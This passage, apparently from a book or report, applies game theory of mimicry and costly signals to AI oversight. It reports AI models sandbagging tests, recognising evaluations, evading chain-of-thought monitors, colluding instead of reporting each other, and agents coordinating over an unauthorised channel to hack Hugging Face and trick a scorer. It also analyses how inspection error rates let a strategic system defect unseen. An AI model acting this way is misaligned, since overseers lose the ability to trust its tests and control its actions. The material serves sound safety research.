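Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya asked in 2007 how the outcome depends on the probability p that a player sees the other's preferences rather than learning nothing about them. If p is 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, because nobody can respond to a person's unusual preferences. In the running game, only mutual defection is then stable. If p is 1 or close enough to 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the running game means mutual cooperation. If p is only slightly above 0, a stable outcome in which nobody randomises must still be a Nash equilibrium,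 but some equilibria that were stable at 0 no longer are.

These results describe what a stable outcome must be like, but a stable outcome may not exist. Heller and Mohlin show that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, no outcome is stable when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Mutual defection is not evolutionarily stable because mutants can use a "secret handshake", a signal that lets them recognise each other and cooperate. If two mutants who meet recognise each other with probability p, they get 2p each on average, while defectors get 0. Even when p is only 0.05, the mutants get 0.1 more than defectors do.

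Mutual cooperation fails because cooperators who cannot see whom they are facing must tolerate a small risk of defection. Otherwise the first few defectors would make everyone stop cooperating. A cooperator who cares only about what the two players do will accept the same risk from someone she can see. A mutant who visibly prefers to defect 2 per cent of the time can therefore earn 2.02. But if p is 1, cooperators always recognise each other, so they can refuse to cooperate with anyone who would ever defect.

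Cooperators can avoid this difficulty if their preferences also depend on what kind of person the other player is. They can then defect whenever they see that the other player is of a different kind, however rarely that player would defect, and still cooperate when they see nothing. A defector in the running game would earn 3(1 − p), which is less than 2 if p is above 1/3, the same threshold as for α. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) found that, with such preferences, any symmetric outcome that gives the players more than their minimax payoff can be stable if players see each other's preferences perfectly or almost perfectly. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, as with Tennenholtz's programs.

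Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt considered what happens if people have to pay to find out whether a partner is trustworthy. The earlier trust game, in which player 1 can pay k to inspect player 2, shows how this affects the evolution of honesty. Suppose some people in player 2's position have a conscience that makes them cooperate, and the rest always defect. With k at 0.1, player 1 inspects when between 10 and 90 per cent of people in that position are honest, and honesty spreads. Above 90 per cent she stops inspecting and honesty declines, so the honest share tends to settle at 90 per cent, the rate at which player 2 cooperated in the earlier equilibrium. Below 10 per cent she walks away from everyone, so a conscience brings no advantage and inspection cannot help the first few honest people to spread.

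### Deception that evolves with preferences

So far, mimics have had no way to change p. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson objected that the signals that reveal people's feelings also evolve, and that a theory of evolving preferences must explain them too. Heller and Mohlin begin to do this by letting people evolve the ability to deceive.

In their model, each person has preferences and a level of cognitive skill. Skill has a downside, perhaps because it requires a larger brain or takes time away from learning something else. When two people meet, the more skilled one may deceive the other. If she does, she sees his preferences, hides her own and can make him believe anything about what she intends to do. He then chooses his best response to that belief. If she fails, or they are equally skilled, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on those preferences.

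Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the cost of a level of skill divided by the probability that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level. If several levels are available, the effective cost is the lowest of these ratios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable if and only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator does not exceed this cost. In the running game, that gain is 1.

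For example, suppose a mutant can acquire a skill that costs 0.3 and deceives cooperators 20 per cent of the time. Its effective cost is 1.5. She gets 3 when the deception succeeds and can get 2 by cooperating when it fails, so she averages 1.9 after subtracting the cost of the skill, which is less than a cooperator's 2. If another skill costs 0.6 and works 80 per cent of the time, its effective cost is 0.75. She then averages 2.2, and cooperation is unstable.

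When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest level of skill, because there is nothing to gain from deceiving people who will cooperate anyway. When deception takes too little effort, no outcome is stable. Even mutual defection fails, because the most skilled people cannot deceive each other, so mutants among them can recognize each other by their preferences and cooperate. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when people with different levels of skill coexist and cooperate less.

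Heller and Mohlin's model gives deceivers a lot of power, since a victim will believe even a promise that nobody in the population ever keeps. They expect that cooperation would remain stable if deceivers were less powerful. But the result also depends on players seeing each other perfectly whenever deception fails. If they see each other only some of the time, cooperation becomes unstable again, however costly deception is, unless preferences can depend on the other player's type.

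### What can stop the cycle

A signal can resist mimics if it is harder to fake than to send honestly, as Frank thought was true of emotional displays. In the running example, cooperation is safe if sending the signal reduces a mimic's payoff by over 1 more than it reduces a cooperator's, and the cooperator's reduction is less than the 2 she gains from the signal.

A signal that costs everyone the same can still deter mimics if they gain less from it than cooperators do. *Signals of belonging* (Macanovic and colleagues, 2024) suggests that harmful or wasteful norms, such as extensive tattooing, arose to distinguish group members from outsiders. In its simulations of a trust game, such norms emerge from random acts of signalling in the minority groups that benefit most from cooperating among themselves. Suppose that in the running game a tattoo costs 10, and members cooperate with anyone who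 has one until they hear that the person has defected. A member who plays with 20 others gains 40 from cooperation, well above the cost of the tattoo. A mimic who cheats three people before word spreads gains only 9, which is less than the tattoo cost him.

The most direct protection against imitators is a single mechanism that produces both the signal and the behaviour, as in the amoeba. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, if no mutation could change behaviour without also changing the tag, u would be 0 and cooperators would be more common whenever b exceeded c. If that link broke, a single mutant that kept the tag but stopped helping could start the cycle again.

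Cooperators might instead become better at detecting mimics, but this can lead to a race in which both sides keep improving, as may also happen when developers train an AI system against a detector. Heller and Mohlin find that a population can remain highly skilled if its members' preferences depend on what kind of person they meet. Nobody gains by becoming less skilled, because the others would notice and refuse to cooperate. Deceiving such a population must also bring a net loss. In the running game, each person gains 2 from cooperating, so skill that reduces each person's payoff by 0.6 would leave them with 1.4. The skill could use up almost all of the 2 before the arrangement broke down, so successful detection may preserve cooperation without much of its benefit.

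Punishing exposed mimics makes deception less attractive even if people get no better at detecting it. In the example where a mimic gives up 0.6 of her payoff to deceive people 80 per cent of the time, she did well partly because she could still cooperate when the deception failed. If cooperators defected against anyone they caught trying to deceive them, she would average only 1.8 and would do better to cooperate honestly.

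If people discover mimics only after they cheat, the penalty must be large enough to offset what mimics gain when they escape. *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023) finds in a simulation that punishing free riders removes those who defect openly and keeps cooperation high. Goodman distinguishes these open defectors from mimics, who pass as cooperators and defect once they have tricked a partner into cooperating. In the running game, a mimic gains 1 each time he cheats a cooperator. If others expose him one time in ten, the penalty must be greater than 10 to deter him.

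## Inspection of AI systems as imperfect detection

An AI system that behaves well only when someone is checking is also a mimic. Developers can inspect it before releasing it, users before relying on it, and other agents before dealing with it, but inspections are sometimes wrong. Adding these errors to the earlier trust game shows how accurate an inspection must be to support trust. The payoffs are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate any real risk.

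### The trust game with inspection errors

The inspector can walk away, trust the system, or pay k to inspect it and then trust it unless the inspection flags it. The inspection flags a defecting system with probability d and a cooperating one with probability f. The table gives the inspector's expected payoff first.

| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
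| **Trust** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Inspect** | 1 − f − k, 1 − f | −(1 − d) − k, 2(1 − d) |

Suppose she inspects with probability s and otherwise trusts the system blindly. If it cooperates, only a false alarm can cost it the deal, so it expects 1 − sf. If it defects, it expects 2(1 − sd). The two are equal when

s = 1/(2d − f).

Now let x be the probability that the system cooperates. Compared with blind trust, inspecting saves her 1 when it catches a defection and loses her 1 when it raises a false alarm. This is worth exactly k when (1 − x)d − xf = k, which gives

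x = (d − k)/(d + f).

Since s cannot exceed 1, d must be at least (1 + f)/2. And x must be at least 1/2, because otherwise she would rather walk away.

With d = 0.8, f = 0.1 and k = 0.05, she inspects 67 per cent of the time and the system cooperates 83 per cent of the time. She gets 0.67 on average and the system gets 0.93. If d drops below 0.55, the system defects and she walks away, because even if she inspected every time, the system would average more than 0.9 by defecting and only 0.9 by cooperating.

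If inspection were perfect at the same cost, the system would cooperate 95 per cent of the time. With these error rates, even free inspection would raise cooperation only to 89 per cent. If the system cooperated more often than that, most flags would be false alarms and she would do better to ignore them.

A binding policy would help her. If she had to inspect two-thirds of the time and act on every flag, the system would have no reason to defect, and she would get 0.9 when it cooperated.

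The required detection rate d rises with the temptation to defect. If defecting on a trusting partner yields g times the payoff of cooperating, d must be at least 1 − (1 − f)/g. In Kovařík and colleagues' example of Alice and Bobble, g is 6, so with f at 0.1 the inspection would have to catch 85 per cent of defections. A company whose system falls short of the threshold gets no deal, so it has a reason to make the system easier to understand or to subsidise its inspection. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions both possibilities.

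### When an AI system counts as a player

In this model, the system's behaviour depends on how well and how often people inspect it, unlike that of an ordinary bug. Something must adapt the behaviour to the inspection, but the system need not want anything. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that it is enough for a system to behave as if it reasoned strategically.

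Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because people had programmed them to detect the tests and switch modes. Digital organisms evolved a similar deception that nobody intended. Researchers tried to keep them from evolving fast replication by checking their replication rate during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

To plan such behaviour itself, an AI system would need goals that conflict with the inspector's, the ability to reason strategically and some awareness of its situation. Current models show some of these traits. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to give wrong answers about biology because high scores would have prevented its deployment. It then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly.

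What a test result proves depends on whether the system is strategic. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be safe or misaligned. Its developer will release it for 10,000 tasks if it passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1 per cent of tasks whether or not it was being tested, an assistant that passed every test would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

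A strategic assistant that could not tell tests from real tasks, and gained nothing from completing tasks honestly, would do best to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests and, if it passed, would sabotage about ten real tasks. Realistic tests would therefore catch many misaligned assistants and limit sabotage by the rest. But if the assistant could recognise every test, it would pass them all and sabotage as many real tasks as it liked.

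### What different inspections reveal

A behavioural test shows what a system does in the situations that someone thought to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much depends on the choice of situations. In a set of very difficult hacking exercises, Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never attacked the off-limits servers that OpenAI had planted as bait. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 55.4 per cent of runs.

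But the UK government's AI Security Institute ran other simulated hacking exercises and saw Astra attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. If runs are independent, 20 runs with the first instructions would reveal at least one attack about 92 per cent of the time, and 20 runs with the second about 8 per cent. Behavioural tests therefore have no single detection rate. They are also poor at detecting deliberate underperformance, because a poor result looks the same whether or not the system could have done better.

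Monitors can also read an agent's actions while it works. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second task. The best monitor that read only actions had an AUROC of 0.977. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not determine d and f, which depend on the score at which the monitor flags a case.

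Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, which can reveal a plan as well as its result. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read this reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI's main measure combines detection and false alarms. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems without being noticed. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms.

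An activation probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with hidden tasks, the best probe scored 0.987 on agents built on the model Qwen3.5-397B, slightly better than the monitors that read actions. They also trained models to have particular hidden goals. Two of these models gave the same denial of a goal, and only one was lying. Readers could not have identified the lie from the text alone, but the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

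*AgentDecept* (2026) reports weaker results for simpler probes, which read the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed records of what Gemini agents had done under pressure. The table shows the trust game applied to the published rates, with k set to 0.05.

| What the probe looked for | d | f | Least d for trust | Inspector checks | System cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about a hidden goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 54% | 92% |
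| Falsification (*AgentDecept*) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 90% | 88% |
| Falsification, stricter threshold | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.51 | No trust | No trust |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.51 | No trust | No trust |

The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but halving its false-alarm rate cut its detection rate by two-thirds. These figures also overstate its performance, because the detection rate is per record while the false-alarm rate is per turn. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one over 20 turns. Trust would then require a d of at least 0.67, which this probe does not reach.

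An inspector needs access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to run probes on the model itself. With the weights, she can also change the model's internal state and see how its behaviour responds. Nobody can understand the weights just by looking at them, so both their value to the inspector and the error rate of the inspection depend on the method she uses. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite one study in which tools of this kind did not help an automated auditor.

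Training records show what a system learned from and what its developers rewarded. Inspectors could use them to settle questions that the system's answers cannot, such as which of two identical denials is a lie. The records also reveal trends. For example, OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased during training. No one appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for inspecting training records, so their value in the trust game cannot yet be calculated.

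### Telling a test from real use

A system that recognises every test can defect in real use without changing anything the inspector sees. Trust then fails, as it does in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem when deviations are undetectable.

Trust may fail even if the system recognises only some inspections. In the example with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, suppose the system behaves well whenever it recognises an inspection and defects otherwise. If it recognises a share a of inspections and never mistakes real use for an inspection, the effective detection rate is 0.8 − 0.7a. This rate falls below the 0.55 needed for trust once the system recognises more than about 36 per cent of inspections.

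More tests do not always help detect defection. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test or on a real task. If real tasks often contain such signs, the system can behave well until it sees one that marks a task as real, and no number of tests will catch it. If tests are more likely than real tasks to contain such signs, a task without one is probably real. The system may then defect on tasks without a sign, so further tests that also lack one could catch it.

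Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. If the scores a model gave the transcripts followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean recognising about two-thirds of tests while mistaking one real use in ten for a test. In the example, that would be more than enough to destroy trust. However, these models read whole transcripts, whereas a system in the middle of a task has less information to go on.

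The ability to tell tests from deployment may also be detectable inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI found this in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs on simulated versions of its employees' coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. These figures probably understate awareness because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning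 it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the system behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. But Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while inducing that awareness reduced it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

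Both findings can be right. A model with nothing to hide will behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so small differences in most models' behaviour are weak evidence about a model that would defect.

The direction of the distortion depends on the test. As IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, a system might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid extra scrutiny, but on a test of how it tends to behave, it might seem more honest or cooperative than it is.

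### Falling monitorability

A model's reasoning can help show whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes the decline mostly to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that read everything generally did worse too. Monitors that read only actions did better, though in one test this was because Astra concealed its misbehaviour more clumsily than Sol.

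Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models to do things such as avoid certain words while thinking through a problem. For chains of thought of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch this, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

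Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra also broke fewer security and safety restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but this result is less reassuring because Astra can recognise some tests.

OpenAI has not yet explained the increase in control. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts still worried about the architecture, because other companies might take the same approach further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that this kind of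 monitoring will very probably stop working within a year. OpenAI says that similar declines in future models would soon greatly reduce its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

### Training a system to pass

If developers use a good detector in training and penalise a system whenever the detector flags it, the system can avoid the penalty either by becoming safe or by remaining unsafe in a way the detector misses. Kovařík and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that researchers penalised for deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped showing the reasoning but continued the behaviour.

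Simple selection has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems, half of them unsafe, and a detector with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The detector flags 40 of the unsafe systems and five of the safe ones, and the developer discards them. Ten of the remaining 55 are unsafe, so the unsafe share has fallen from 50% to about 18%. If the detector always gives the same result for the same system, its detection rate on the remaining systems is zero, and the developer can learn nothing more by running it again.

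Training on test-like situations can also teach a system to recognise tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that some of Anthropic's tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled situations from its training. Over the later stages of training, the share of these tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

Developers can keep some tests and detectors out of training so that their results remain informative. OpenAI built several of its tests for Astra after training had ended. This approach works only while the tests stay separate from training, because a developer who keeps changing a system until it passes them is also selecting for systems whose problems the tests miss.

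### Do laboratory error rates hold in real use?

All these error rates come from artificial situations, which is a serious objection to using them in the trust game. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial, and the agents that misbehaved in their tests were following instructions. Error rates can also get much worse when the inputs change. In the related problem of detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that changing the format of harmless inputs raised one detector's false-alarm rate to 92 per cent.

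Deception probes have had similar trouble. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded examples fail after trivial changes in style. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that no single probe detects every kind of deception. On one dataset, its general probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe chosen for that kind of deception scored 0.697.

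One way to improve detectors is to train them on more varied examples. In the *Pressure-Testing* experiments, adding just four styles of writing produced probes that also worked on unfamiliar styles, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes improved with more training data.

Developers can also watch for changes in the inputs that would make the old error rates unreliable. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected 86.8 per cent of such changes, with false-alarm rates between 2 and 10 per cent. An alarm is a reason to stop relying on the old values of d and f, but it does not provide new ones.

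A third approach is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. Another model, asked whether Astra's version or the original was real, chose Astra's 42.6 per cent of the time. If it could not tell them apart, it would have chosen Astra's about 50 per cent of the time. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute similarly uses records of its own staff's work with Claude Code to check how realistic its tests are.

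These replies work better for false alarms than for detection. Almost all real use is presumably honest, so a developer can estimate f by checking a sample of flags. To estimate d, she would need to know about the defections the detector missed. This is difficult for OpenAI's most severe category of misbehaviour, for example, where every flag so far has been a false alarm or part of a staged test.

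Because real defections are rare, most flags would also be false alarms. If one task in 1,000 involved a defection, only about 3 per cent of flags would be correct, even with the best probe's true positive rate of 0.94 and false positive rate of 0.03. A developer would need a cheap way to investigate flags, because shutting down the system after each one would cost far more than it saved.

It is therefore safer to treat a laboratory detection rate as an upper limit and ask how far it could fall before trust failed. In the trust game with f at 0.03, the probe's detection rate could fall from 0.94 to about 0.52. If the payoff from defecting were six times the payoff from cooperating, as it is for Bobble, the rate could fall only to 0.84.

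## AI agents that partly see one another

Two AI agents that interact, for example to negotiate a supply contract, may each learn something about the other and act on it. When a developer inspects an AI system, by contrast, only the system is visible.

### What an agent can learn about another

An agent may know which model its partner runs on, see the partner's instructions, read its reasoning, test it with questions, or rely on a third party's certificate. Such information deters the partner from defecting only if the agent would have seen something different if the partner had planned to defect.

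The name of the model fails this test because an agent's owner can tell it to defect without changing the name. Two agents with the same model probably reason alike, so each might treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. But Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that exact copies would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

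Instructions reveal more, but they only partly determine an agent's choice. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. An agent that knows all of these could run a copy of its partner, but if the partner's output is partly random, one run shows only one possible output. The partner's owner could also change the instructions after disclosing them.

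An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan to defect before it acts, unless the agent can disguise the plan. Testing an agent helps only if it cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues show that testing can fail for this reason even when both agents watch an accurate simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents can tell that they are real. Neither can then influence the other's choice, so both defect.

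A certificate establishes only what the certifier checked. One that covers a model's past answers doesn't prevent the owner from giving the model new instructions. It would be stronger evidence if it also guaranteed that nobody could change the instructions before the agent acted.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Some language models cooperate regardless of what they know about their partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the open models Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at high rates whether or not they changed partners, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. Researchers therefore need to compare the same models with and without information about their partner to find out whether that information causes cooperation.

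In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled almost every other name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

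In the main experiment, two agents built on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did this ten times, and before writing each new program, each agent could read the other's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played.

The agents used this ability most in the first game and much less afterwards. They settled on simple versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation even between players who cannot see each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not compare these games with games in which the code was hidden, so their results don't show how much cooperation depended on reading it.

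Visible code did not prevent attempts at deception. In another game, players collect coins on a grid. One agent, told to deceive when useful, wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move. It planned to disguise the simulation as a simple rule for chasing coins. The program had innocent-sounding function names, but anyone who followed the code could still find the simulation. Across both games, agents given these instructions did not do much better than their opponents.

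The researchers also asked pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The agents wrote their programs separately, and two CliqueBots written this way would almost certainly have defected. In ten runs of 20 rounds, the agents' programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did this would have cooperated without recognising any similarity.

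### Agents that think they are playing themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave models much less information. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each received ten points per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Contributing a point therefore lowered a model's payoff by 0.2 and gave the other model 0.8, so b was four times c.

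The researchers told each model in some games that it was playing "another AI agent" and in others that it was playing itself. The models were not really playing themselves in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The second study used different wording, did not keep reminding the models who their partner was, and did not ask for their reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when told it was playing itself.

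| Model | Both told to be selfish, study 1 | Both told to be selfish, study 2 | Both told to seek the common good, study 1 | Both told to seek the common good, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 | +2.6 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 |

In the first study, the partner's name made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Some differences appeared in the first round, before the models had seen any moves, so not all of them were reactions to how the partner played. Long and Teplica describe the effect as slightly less pronounced in the second study, but for these pairings it mostly disappeared or reversed.

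In a third study, each model actually played three copies of itself. Sonnet 4, instructed to seek the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, whereas in the first study it had contributed less. The name of the model can evidently affect cooperation, but whether it raises or lowers it depends on the instructions and the setting. The models rarely mentioned the name in their reasoning, and the researchers do not know why it mattered.

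### Agents that receive a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that information about a partner can cause cooperation. They tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where tit-for-tat is impossible. They gave each model a score for its similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions at each level.

When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

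To explain this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium in which an agent that considers switching strategy expects its partner to make the same switch with probability s. If both agents in the running example are cooperating, each keeps cooperating when s is at least 1/3, by the same calculation as for α. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation expects a payoff of 3s − 1 instead of 0, so it switches if s is above 1/3. An s above 1/3 therefore also rules out mutual defection, which fear of detection alone cannot do.

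However, a similarity score does not directly give the value of s. Many models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and then needed an assumption about what the partner would do otherwise. They most often assumed it would defect, which again gives a threshold of 1/3 in the running game. A few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 2/3, as in the earlier evidential calculation.

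A high similarity score also does not mean that two models will treat each other alike. Suppose Gemma 4, one of the six models that responded steadily to the score, were told that it was 90 per cent similar to GPT-5.4 mini. If both behaved as they did in the experiment, Gemma would cooperate and GPT-5.4 mini would defect.

The models were also poor at judging whether the information was useful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. The source of the score, such as tests of moral judgement or scientific knowledge, made little difference.

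In another part of the study, models read their partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves. They consistently rated the other model as very similar, and cooperated more reliably than when the researchers calculated the score. This helps if the partner will cooperate too, but a model that sees almost every partner as similar has little protection against one that reasons in a familiar style and then defects.

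None of these experiments let a model examine its partner's weights or internal activity, so they don't show whether such access would lead to better-founded cooperation.

### When cooperation is collusion

Developers sometimes rely on AI agents to check each other. In debate, for example, two models argue before a judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's errors. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating on an outcome that they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and collusion is the outcome in which both cooperate.

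Suppose two agents have each seen the other break a rule. Reporting adds 1 to an agent's own payoff and subtracts 3 from the other's. If both stay silent they get 0 each, and if both report they get −2 each. This is the running game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and silence counts as cooperation. The overseer wants both to report, so the conditions that support cooperation elsewhere are dangerous here. Each agent will stay silent if it expects silence from the other and thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other would notice a report and retaliate.

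The overseer could raise the reward for reporting to 2, which would raise this threshold to two-thirds, or let agents report confidentially. If even one agent can report without the other noticing, the theorem on undetectable deviations rules out mutual silence in any equilibrium without randomisation.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore propose treating what agents can learn about each other as a design choice. In their experiment with eight short programs, full cooperation became possible only above a certain level of transparency, so a designer who wanted to prevent collusion would keep the agents below that level. They acknowledge that the theory needs much more work before it can apply to large language models.

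The experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that limiting information will be enough. A designer who hides one agent's code from another can't easily hide that they run on similar models, and some models cooperate because of a meaningless score. A monitor may also need to read an agent's reasoning to do its job, and this could convince it that the two are alike. But the models in those experiments played an abstract game for points, and nobody knows whether a monitor would overlook misconduct for the same reason.

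Withholding information also has no effect if neither agent is tempted to report. Two agents that want the same outcome can stay silent without knowing anything about each other's strategies.

### The Hugging Face incident

Duclaux and colleagues mention a real case of AI agents working together against the purpose of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of the research nonprofit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

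OpenAI had meant to keep its AI agents isolated. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software repository, and around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. They shared tools and stolen credentials and divided up the work. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Many agents thought their tasks were impossible, and their original aim was to trick the program that scored the test.

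Some agents also helped the rest at the expense of their own chances. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It first tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, which limits the evidence. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

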